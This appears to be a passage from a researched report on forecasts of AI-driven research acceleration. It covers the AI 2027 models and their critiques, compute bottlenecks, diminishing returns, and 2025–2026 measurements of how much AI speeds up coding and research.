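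Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it isn't sensible to change the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI improves, a much weaker AI belongs at an earlier and slower point on the same curve. This answers the nanosecond example, but the 45 months still depend on the 10% figure, which was a guess, and would become 90 months at 5%. The original simulation varied the initial doubling time but kept the 10% fixed, and Lifland added uncertainty about the 10% figure only in a May 2025 update.

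#### Why the curve might bend

One of the original forecast's reasons for expecting superexponential growth was wrong. The argument was that companies used to wait longer before releasing their models, and that correcting for this would make the trend bend upward more. titotal showed that the correction would instead make recent growth look slower. If GPT-4 was ready seven months before its release and later models only one month before theirs, the real gap between GPT-4 and those models was six months longer than the gap between their release dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo withdrew the argument.

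They still defended two other arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if a finite amount of effective compute can produce such an AI, growth must be superexponential at some point. titotal found infinite horizons absurd, given how much a person could achieve in even a thousand years. Much of this disagreement is over what a time horizon measures. If it measures how hard tasks are in themselves, there will always be tasks too hard for any AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo measure it against people, so the AI only has to succeed at the tasks people can do, about as quickly and cheaply as they do them.

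The second argument is that longer tasks depend more on general skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialised knowledge, which an AI has to pick up piece by piece, whereas going from a thousand years to two thousand mostly requires getting better at planning, dividing up work and spotting mistakes. These skills help with almost every long task, and with many steps of each one, so progress on long tasks should come more suddenly. titotal doubted that this holds for LLMs, which learn from examples. An amateur could do a week's programming job by following tutorials, but there are far fewer examples to learn from for a job that takes an experienced person a year.

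Both arguments give better evidence that the curve eventually bends than of when it bends, and the forecast depends on an early bend, at horizons of minutes and hours. Lifland tested this by estimating how hard various doublings would be before checking what the estimates implied for the curve. They implied that it was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones, and Lifland expected the bend to become substantial only somewhere between weeks and months. The original forecast had also expressed more doubt about infinite horizons than the reply did, with a footnote saying it wasn't clear that AI would ever have one, because people too succeed less often on longer tasks.

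Lifland has nevertheless become more confident in superexponential growth. The December reply said that 45% had been too low, and in the AXRP interview Lifland put the probability at about 90%, with wide uncertainty about the strength of the effect. Lifland also said the method's two biggest limitations are that the curve's shape is hard to choose and that people disagree wildly about the horizon an automated coder needs. New data may not settle either question soon, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy for the best models, whose 50% horizon had reached about 14 hours by the time of the interview.

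#### The fit to past data

titotal then ran the model backwards to see whether it matched the horizons METR had already measured. With median settings, the exponential version fitted roughly and the superexponential version fitted badly. titotal also drew two curves that both went neatly through METR's eleven data points. One gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six such curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the SC anywhere from less than a year away to never.

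Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with the critique that many curves fit the data. They blamed most of the bad fit on a programming error. Correcting it made the superexponential version fit past data much better and the exponential version fit worse. They admitted that the improvement was luck, since they hadn't tested their model against past data before publishing it. They also gave less weight to the oldest AI models, because METR had measured those on a different set of very short tasks.

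The RE-Bench extrapolation had a similar problem. Its S-shaped curve depends on an assumed maximum score of about 2. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the best fit implied that AI was already close to it. The simulation used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement instead of the fitted curve, and Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended the assumed maximum because METR's reference solutions already scored well above the fitted one. But they accepted that the model might have been better without RE-Bench, which they had included before METR published its time horizons.

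titotal also discovered that a graph the team had circulated as the forecast's prediction didn't come from the model at all. Lifland agreed that it wasn't representative and apologised.

#### The interpolation of speedups

The programming error was that the code applied exponential growth to the whole speedup multiplier v instead of to the extra speed, v − 1. Halfway to the SC, v was therefore 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace took 31 months instead of 39.

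titotal had noticed the problem by running the multiplier backwards. In 2022 it came out at about 0.6, which would mean that AI was making research slower than if nobody had used it. The forecasters themselves believed that AI had sped up algorithmic progress by somewhere between 3% and 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the error, and correcting it moved the median SC date back by about nine months.

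Other corrections had already moved the forecast further. The May update drew on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. In it, Lifland changed the time horizon model to account properly for diminishing returns to research, which added 13 months. Lifland also replaced the fixed 45% chance of superexponential growth with one that starts lower and rises as horizons get longer, which added five months. titotal saw no reason for growth to turn superexponential partway through. Lifland answered that the case for it is much stronger at long horizons than at short ones.

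Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in the time horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The corrections alone nearly doubled the median forecast's length, which had been a little over two years.

titotal's broader conclusion was that nobody should base life decisions on a model with so little theory or evidence behind it. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that people have to make such decisions anyway. Someone choosing whether to go to law school is betting on when AGI will arrive, with or without a model, and in their view "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". This is a reasonable defence of building the model, but it doesn't make the results precise. The corrections show that a single line of code could move the date by most of a year, and the shape of the curve,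 which matters more, is still a matter of judgement.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

The second stage begins with the SC. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a company has one in March 2027 and that training compute stops growing, and they defined three further milestones. The first is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which in this forecast must also be 30 times as fast as the best human researcher and 30 times as numerous as the company's staff. The second is the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. The third is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which has a similar lead over the best human in every kind of cognitive work.

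For each step, they estimated how long a fixed number of human researchers would need with a fixed stock of computers and no help from the new AI. They then divided that time by the research speedup multiplier, which rises from one milestone to the next.

| Step | Human-only years (80% range) | Multiplier, start to end | Simulated years (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | 5 to 25 | 0.3 |
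| SAR to SIAR | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The median time to reach ASI was about a year, which puts ASI in April 2028. The 80% range ran from June 2027 to after 2100. This range doesn't reflect uncertainty about the multipliers, because the simulation didn't include any.

#### Where the fivefold speedup came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that an SC would make coding about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up much less. To estimate by how much, they considered how a company would adapt if code were almost free:

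- It could give all its computers to the most important project for a while. At present the project would leave them idle while people wrote code. They estimated a gain of 1.5 to 3 times.
- It could favour research that needs only small experiments, for a gain of 1.2 to 2.
- It could waste less computing power, by catching bugs in advance and stopping failed experiments early, for another 1.2 to 2.
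- It could run more elaborate experiments that test several things at once, for 1.1 to 1.5.
- It would lose a little because the AI coders are all copies with the same blind spots, which they counted as a factor of 0.8 to 1.

The product of these factors was 5.8, with a 90% range from 3.4 to 10, and they rounded it down to 5. All the factors are guesses. The calculation also assumes that the gains multiply, which is doubtful because a company that has already stopped wasting computing power gains less from cheaper experiments.

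There is some evidence that this method overestimates the multiplier. When Kokotajlo and Lifland applied it to the SAR, they got 417, which they found implausible, so they used 25 instead, based mainly on small surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies estimated the effect of having 30 copies of everyone at their company, each working 30 times as fast. Their direct estimates of the speedup in overall AI progress averaged about 5, but their estimates for individual sources of speed multiplied to about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledged that the SC's multiplier might be too high for the same reason. However, they had also left out any help an SC would give in choosing experiments.

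#### Working the step from SC to SAR

The four years of human-only research come from averaging several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought there was a 15% chance that the first SC would already be a SAR, or very nearly. They gave a 25% chance that it would only need new training environments, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the new training would also need much more compute, so people would first have to find more efficient algorithms, which would take about five years. The remaining 30% was for something more basic being missing, such as a way to learn from much less data or to learn without a clear measure of success. They estimated that this would also take about five years, with a range from 2 to 15, and argued that the field had overcome many similar barriers in the previous decade.

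At the SC's multiplier of 5, four years of research would take 9.6 months. At the SAR's multiplier of 25, it would take just under two. The actual time lies in between, because the multiplier rises as the work proceeds. If a step needs H years of human-only research and the multiplier grows exponentially from m1 to m2 along the way, it takes

H × (1/m1 − 1/m2)/ln(m2/m1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With H at 4, m1 at 5 and m2 at 25, this gives 4 × 0.16/1.61, or about 0.4 years. The published median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because of the 15% of cases in which there is nothing left to do. FutureSearch's forecasters put it at 0.55 years.

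If something basic is missing, the case is similar to the new-paradigm branch. By the same formula, five years of human-only research would take six months. But the formula assumes that AI gets steadily better at research as the work proceeds. If the problem is a single missing idea, AI may improve very little until somebody has that idea. If the multiplier stays at 5, five years of human-only research would take one year, and fifteen years would take three.

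Kokotajlo and Lifland also considered only futures in which an SC exists by March 2027. They argued that most obstacles serious enough to rule out a SAR in 2027 would have ruled out an SC as well. Their five-year estimate therefore applies to a world in which current methods have already worked very well, and someone who expects a harder obstacle should use a larger number.

#### A century of research in under a year

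For the step from SAR to SIAR, Kokotajlo and Lifland borrowed Davidson's assumption that each doubling of total research improves the AI by the same factor. They supposed that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as the company's median researcher and five more to reach the SAR, so total research grows by a factor of 1.5. The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so it takes two more increases of that size. This brings the total to 15 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 34 years, of which 19 are still to be done. The result is sensitive to the starting guess. If reaching the SAR took ten more years instead of five, the next step would need 60.

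*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the human-only times add up to well over a century. The three medians in the table total 118 years, so the forecast of about a year depends almost entirely on the multipliers. If AI never sped up research more than fivefold, the same work would take about 24 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection from Amdahl's law, that the parts of research AI can't speed up will hold back the rest. They answered that choosing better experiments reduces the work in every other part. Suppose that running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up. If AI chooses experiments that are four times as informative, the company needs only a quarter as many, and research can still go more than twice as fast. This argument works well for a SAR, which has excellent research taste, but much less well for the SC, which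 by definition only has to be good at coding.

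## Why faster coding does not speed up progress one for one

Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times as fast but research only about five times as fast. During 2025 and 2026, economists and AI forecasters argued over how to estimate the research speedup from the coding speedup. They mostly argued about two things that slow research: laboratories have limited computers for testing ideas, and each software improvement tends to take more work than the one before.

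### The experiment bottleneck

A researcher with an idea for training LLMs more efficiently usually has to test it by training models with and without the change and comparing them, which takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%. Even if coding took no time, OpenAI's researchers would still be competing for the same chips to run their experiments.

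Small experiments need little compute, but their results can be misleading. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Conversely, teaching a model to reason at length before answering was probably pointless with a model as small as GPT-2, but became very important with larger ones.

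How much this matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and experiment compute. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, research has a maximum speed that no amount of labour can exceed. Davidson described this ceiling in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025), using a CES function with ρ at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83. With equal weights on labour and compute, the CES function gives these research speeds:

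| σ | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | no ceiling |

The value of σ greatly affects the speedup from a hundredfold labour uplift, but has little effect on the speedup from a fourfold uplift unless σ is close to zero. Two forecasters who assume different values of σ can therefore agree about the speedup from today's AI and disagree widely about the speedup from an AI that replaces researchers.

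### Two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending decisions of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries over that period. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company should respond by buying far more of it per researcher. If the two only work together, the ratio should hardly change. For a company that minimises its costs, this gives

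ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H the number of staff, w the average wage and p the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu fitted the equation to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and allowed for lasting differences between companies. They got a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

They then considered that bigger models might need bigger experiments. In their second version, the input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, so research compute counts only relative to training compute, T:

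ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) × ln T

The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in this model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The conclusion reverses because models grew faster than compute got cheaper, so the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose, and it rose faster than wages.

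The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio, one to three, to every other company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, and they acknowledged that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements.

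The first estimate stays above 2 when the sample includes only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, but drops to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They described the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but a value below 1 implies a ceiling, and a value above 2 does not. The margin of error around 0.89 does include 1.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive. They suggested giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

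### Can automated researchers work around the limit?

The optimistic case is that researchers with more time to think can get more out of each experiment. *AI 2027* made this argument when estimating its fivefold speedup. Some historical evidence suggests that useful experiments can be small. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations used to train the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, a standard AI chip, or under a cap equal to the computing power used to train GPT-2.

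Better extrapolation from small experiments to large models would also help. A laboratory that can predict a frontier model's behaviour from experiments a thousandth of its size can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-size test would use. Whitfill and Wu kept this ability fixed, but automated researchers might improve it. If they needed experiments only a tenth as large as people do, the same chips could run ten times as many.

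A very low σ is also hard to reconcile with history, at least in the version that counts raw compute. If research needed people and chips in fixed proportions, hiring more researchers would have achieved nothing a few years ago, when laboratories had a hundredth of the compute. But models were smaller then, so the same compute allowed more experiments at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu's second version makes this adjustment, and whether it holds depends on how many useful ideas people can test only on large models.

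Barnett's data also give the pessimists some support. The other half of the innovations needed more compute than the caps allowed, and the compute requirement doubled every year among innovations that used significant resources. Counting innovations also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as a major advance.

Running AI coding agents also takes chips that could be used for experiments, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can't add AI labour without giving up some experiments. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

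Some models leave out one of the inputs, which avoids the question. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker assumed, partly to simplify the calculation, that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress, so AI labour has no effect on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models how AI labour replaces human labour and leaves a full account of compute to future research.

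### Greenblatt's conversion rule

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a compromise between these positions. In his rule, the pace of software progress is proportional to

(labour speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is a Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 1. Labour speed means serial uplift, or how many times faster each person works. If everyone worked twice as fast and had twice the compute, progress would be twice as fast. With compute fixed, software progress speeds up by the labour uplift to the power 0.55, so a fourfold uplift makes it about 2.1 times as fast. Doubling the speed of progress takes a labour uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

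Doubling the overall pace of AI progress takes more, because bigger training runs supply part of it. Greenblatt attributed two-thirds of progress to software, which then has to go 2.5 times as fast. This requires a labour uplift of about 5.3. He considered exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the requirements change a great deal across that range:

| Exponent on labour | Labour uplift that doubles software progress | Labour uplift that doubles overall progress |
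|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

Anthropic gave a still higher requirement in April 2026, when it said that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it had observed, which implies roughly 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical of this figure. His rule would give it only if the exponent on labour were about 0.25.

Coding has to speed up by even more than labour does, because it is only part of the work. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and code and other work also combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, coding must be about 12 times as fast to raise effective labour 3.5 times. Under Amdahl's law instead, even instant coding would only double effective labour, so software progress would be less than 1.5 times as fast.

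The exponents are guesses, and Greenblatt meant the rule only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, so it is better suited to the gains from coding tools than to a fully automated laboratory. The rule also describes the pace of progress at only one moment and leaves out diminishing returns.

### Each further gain costs more

Davidson's 2023 model summarised diminishing returns with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Forecasters can estimate r from two growth rates. If both have been steady for some time, then

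r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

Cunningham and colleagues took both to be tripling each year, which puts r at 1, the threshold for acceleration without more computers. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got ranges that extend from below 1 to above it. Davidson and Thomas Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 with a midpoint of 1.2. They gave about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

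The estimates vary so much largely because nobody knows how fast software improves. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. If research effort triples each year, tenfold growth makes r about 2.1 instead of 1. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several well-known estimates agree on roughly threefold or fourfold a year only by accident, because some measure training efficiency and others measure the efficiency of running a finished model.

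Because of diminishing returns, a constant multiplier gives research only a fixed head start, and its effect on the pace fades surprisingly quickly, whatever r is. Suppose research effort triples every year without AI, and AI then multiplies it by m, once and for all. After t years, the growth rate of software efficiency, relative to what it would have been without AI, is

m × 3^t / (1 + m × (3^t − 1))

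If m is 2, progress is twice as fast at first, but only 1.2 times as fast after one year and 1.06 times after two. After two years the field is about seven months ahead of its old schedule, and the lead never exceeds about seven and a half months. r determines how much better the software is at that point, but doesn't change the lead in months.

A lasting speedup needs a multiplier that keeps growing, as it might if better software makes better AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong this feedback would have to be, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In past data, a 1% gain in efficiency corresponds to a rise of about 0.065 points on the index. When r is 1, the feedback sustains itself if each 0.065-point rise increases research effort by at least 1%, which is about 15% per full point.

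They compared this threshold with the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.8. Even if AI had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive over that period, which they thought was very likely an overestimate, productivity would have risen by only 9% per point. Research effort would have risen less, by about 5% per point under Greenblatt's rule, because research also needs compute.

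This is some evidence that AI progress was not yet self-reinforcing, but the margin is narrow. With Ho's faster estimate of software progress, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%. Cunningham and colleagues also expected the gain per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Many small steps or a few large ones

All these calculations assume that software efficiency grows smoothly with research. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the threefold figure, fitted such a trend to language models from 2012 to 2023. The trend implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 over that period. The study also tested whether new algorithms help large models more than small ones, and reported a negligible effect.

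In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced components of a small modern transformer with older versions, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the transformer, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the individual reductions gives 21.7. Multiplying separate gains together, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did for their superhuman coder, may therefore overestimate the total gain.

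Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they varied the size of the training run. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend to the compute used in 2023 gives an advantage of several hundredfold. The only other change whose value grew with scale was Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. In their reconstruction, these two changes account for 88% of the gains, measured on a logarithmic scale. All the other changes they counted contributed a combined factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years.

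If most progress consisted of small, independent improvements, automated coders would help a lot, because each improvement takes few resources to write and test and a company could pursue hundreds at once. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, doubling the speed of work on such improvements would have made efficiency grow only about 12% faster. The research speedup multiplier would then depend mainly on whether AI helps people find the rare large advances, and faster programming may do little for that. These advances may also look unimpressive in small experiments, so finding them could take a lot of compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a similar point about conceptual breakthroughs, and adds that developers may need years to make one work on existing hardware and infrastructure.

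A few large steps would also mean that forecasters have overestimated r. Much of what looked like the product of research would really be the product of bigger training runs, which got more and more out of inventions that already existed. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

C = min(A, T) × T

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. Once A reaches T, better algorithms add nothing until somebody builds a bigger computer. But they also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected training runs to keep growing, and if compute stopped growing, they might look for a different kind.

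The experiments used small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the results for 2023 depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also ran no experiments on training data, which may have mattered more than any algorithm. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and attributed most of the gains to the datasets, but they called it naive to conclude that the work on models had been much less important.

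Data would probably limit the multiplier less than other inputs, because AI can filter text, write synthetic examples and build practice environments for other AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering is a one-time gain, but that AI could keep producing material for the later stages of training. Data about real jobs may be harder to get, since people have to do the work before anyone can record it. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

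## How the speedup was measured between 2025 and mid-2026

Models that convert faster coding into faster research start from an estimate of how much AI helps, which is hard to measure. Estimates from early 2025 to mid-2026 range from a 19% slowdown to a fourfold speedup. AI improved a great deal over that period, which explains part of the range. Much of the rest arises because randomised trials, staff surveys and counts of code measure different things.

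### Randomised trials

METR ran its first trial in the first half of 2025, when coding tools were much weaker than they are now. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed bug fixes and new features they wanted to work on, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

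The programmers did 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and AI made them 19% slower (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%.

Earlier field studies had found gains of 14% to 51% by counting things like lines of code or changes submitted. AI can raise those counts without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing. In METR's trial, the programmers defined each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so longer code couldn't make AI look better.

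Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to the setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before. The slowdown is therefore no guide to how current tools affect programmers' speed. The gap between the speedup programmers believed they got and the measured effect still matters, because many later estimates of the speedup depend on what people believe.

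METR (2026) started a larger trial in August 2025, in which 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, did more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% for the returning developers, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and by 4% for the new ones, making them 1.04 times as fast. Neither result is clearly different from no effect, since the confidence interval runs from a 38% cut to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% cut to a 9% increase for the new ones.

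METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

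This kind of selection can hide most of a speedup. Suppose ten tasks would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. AI makes a developer 1.25 times as fast across all ten tasks. If the developer keeps the two tasks with 80% savings out of the trial, the measured speedup is only 1.05 times.

Time had also become difficult to measure, because developers who run AI agents often work on something else while they wait and can't easily report how long one task took. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data and estimates speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context. One estimate adjusts for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a high speedup, and still comes to only about 20%. But nobody knows how much AI would have helped with work that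 never entered the trial. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method unreliable for current tools and mentions automated analysis of people's coding-agent transcripts as an alternative.

Even without these problems, such a trial would measure coding uplift on a list of tasks from open-source projects. Researchers at an AI company also read, plan and argue about results, and they may choose different tasks once AI makes some of them quick to do.

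### Surveys of laboratory staff

Anthropic has asked its staff how much more productive its models make them. In February 2026, 16 people estimated gains of 30% to 700% from Claude Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the median as 2 times and the mean as 2.5 times. In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card, its report on each new model, for Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Staff estimated their uplift over having no AI at a geometric mean of about 4 times.

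The poll behind this figure had 130 respondents from Anthropic's research teams. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the respondents estimated how much more they produced on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic found the answer plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers can overestimate the benefit of AI. The quick rise from 2.5 to 4 is also weak evidence of a trend, because Anthropic changed the sample size and the kind of average.

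METR (2026) distinguishes two meanings of productivity. Speed is how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and value is how much more useful a person's work has become. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, that week's tasks would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the speed gain is 3.9. But without AI, the researcher would probably have skipped the website and lost very little, so the gain in value could be close to zero.

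Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI increased the speed and the value of their work. The median reported gain was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on how METR worded the question. For one of the value questions, the median estimate was 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and the median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5x. METR guessed that Anthropic's respondents might have been thinking about speed rather than value, which would make their estimates too high.

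One of the value questions asked how long the respondent would need to produce equally valuable work without AI, which roughly measures serial uplift. Another asked how many copies of the respondent the team would have to hire to replace the AI, which measures parallel uplift. Parallel uplift should be larger, but METR did not clearly find this. People may not think carefully enough to tell the two questions apart.

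The survey has other weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may have had unusual views on AI. Seven respondents reported a value gain of ten or more on at least two questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, although they may have overcorrected. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month, but METR treated this as weak evidence because employers get most of the benefit when staff produce more.

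#### METR's review of an earlier survey

In May 2026, METR published a detailed criticism of another Anthropic survey, on whether AI could replace researchers. Anthropic had argued in February that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Because Opus 4.6 had already passed most of Anthropic's automated tests, the argument relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

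METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the survey was too weak to support the conclusion. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "below 50%", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey opened with a statement that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and a table heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could lead respondents to describe the model as less capable.

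Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages and later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model.

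The fourfold figure came from a different and larger poll, so the complaints about wording and answer options don't apply to it, but the complaint about calibration does. METR doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work, and it recommended that companies prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff.

Greenblatt, too, thought 4 was much too high. In a reply to the poll, published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that the serial labour uplift was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. Greenblatt had low confidence in these numbers, but believed that Anthropic employees who had thought carefully about the question would also give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the uplift were 4, Greenblatt's median for the arrival of the Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3.

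### Eight times as much code

Counting what people produce avoids relying on their opinions. Anthropic reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity, not quality.

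In July 2026, Kwa calculated the labour uplift that an eightfold rise would imply if the new code were as concise and as good as the old. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with anything else, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a labour uplift of the square root of 8, or 2.83.

This calculation assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. For a given coding uplift, the result depends heavily on σ. But Kwa started from how much code people produce rather than how fast they produce it, which makes the result much less sensitive to σ.

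Let g be the coding uplift, M the factor by which code output rises, U the labour uplift and β the share of time that went to coding before AI. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the CES function gives

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

and the share of their time that now goes to coding is β × (g/U)^(σ−1). Code output is speed multiplied by time, so

M = g × (g/U)^(σ−1) = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

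With M at 8 and β at one half, these two equations determine both g and U for any given σ:

| σ | Coding uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
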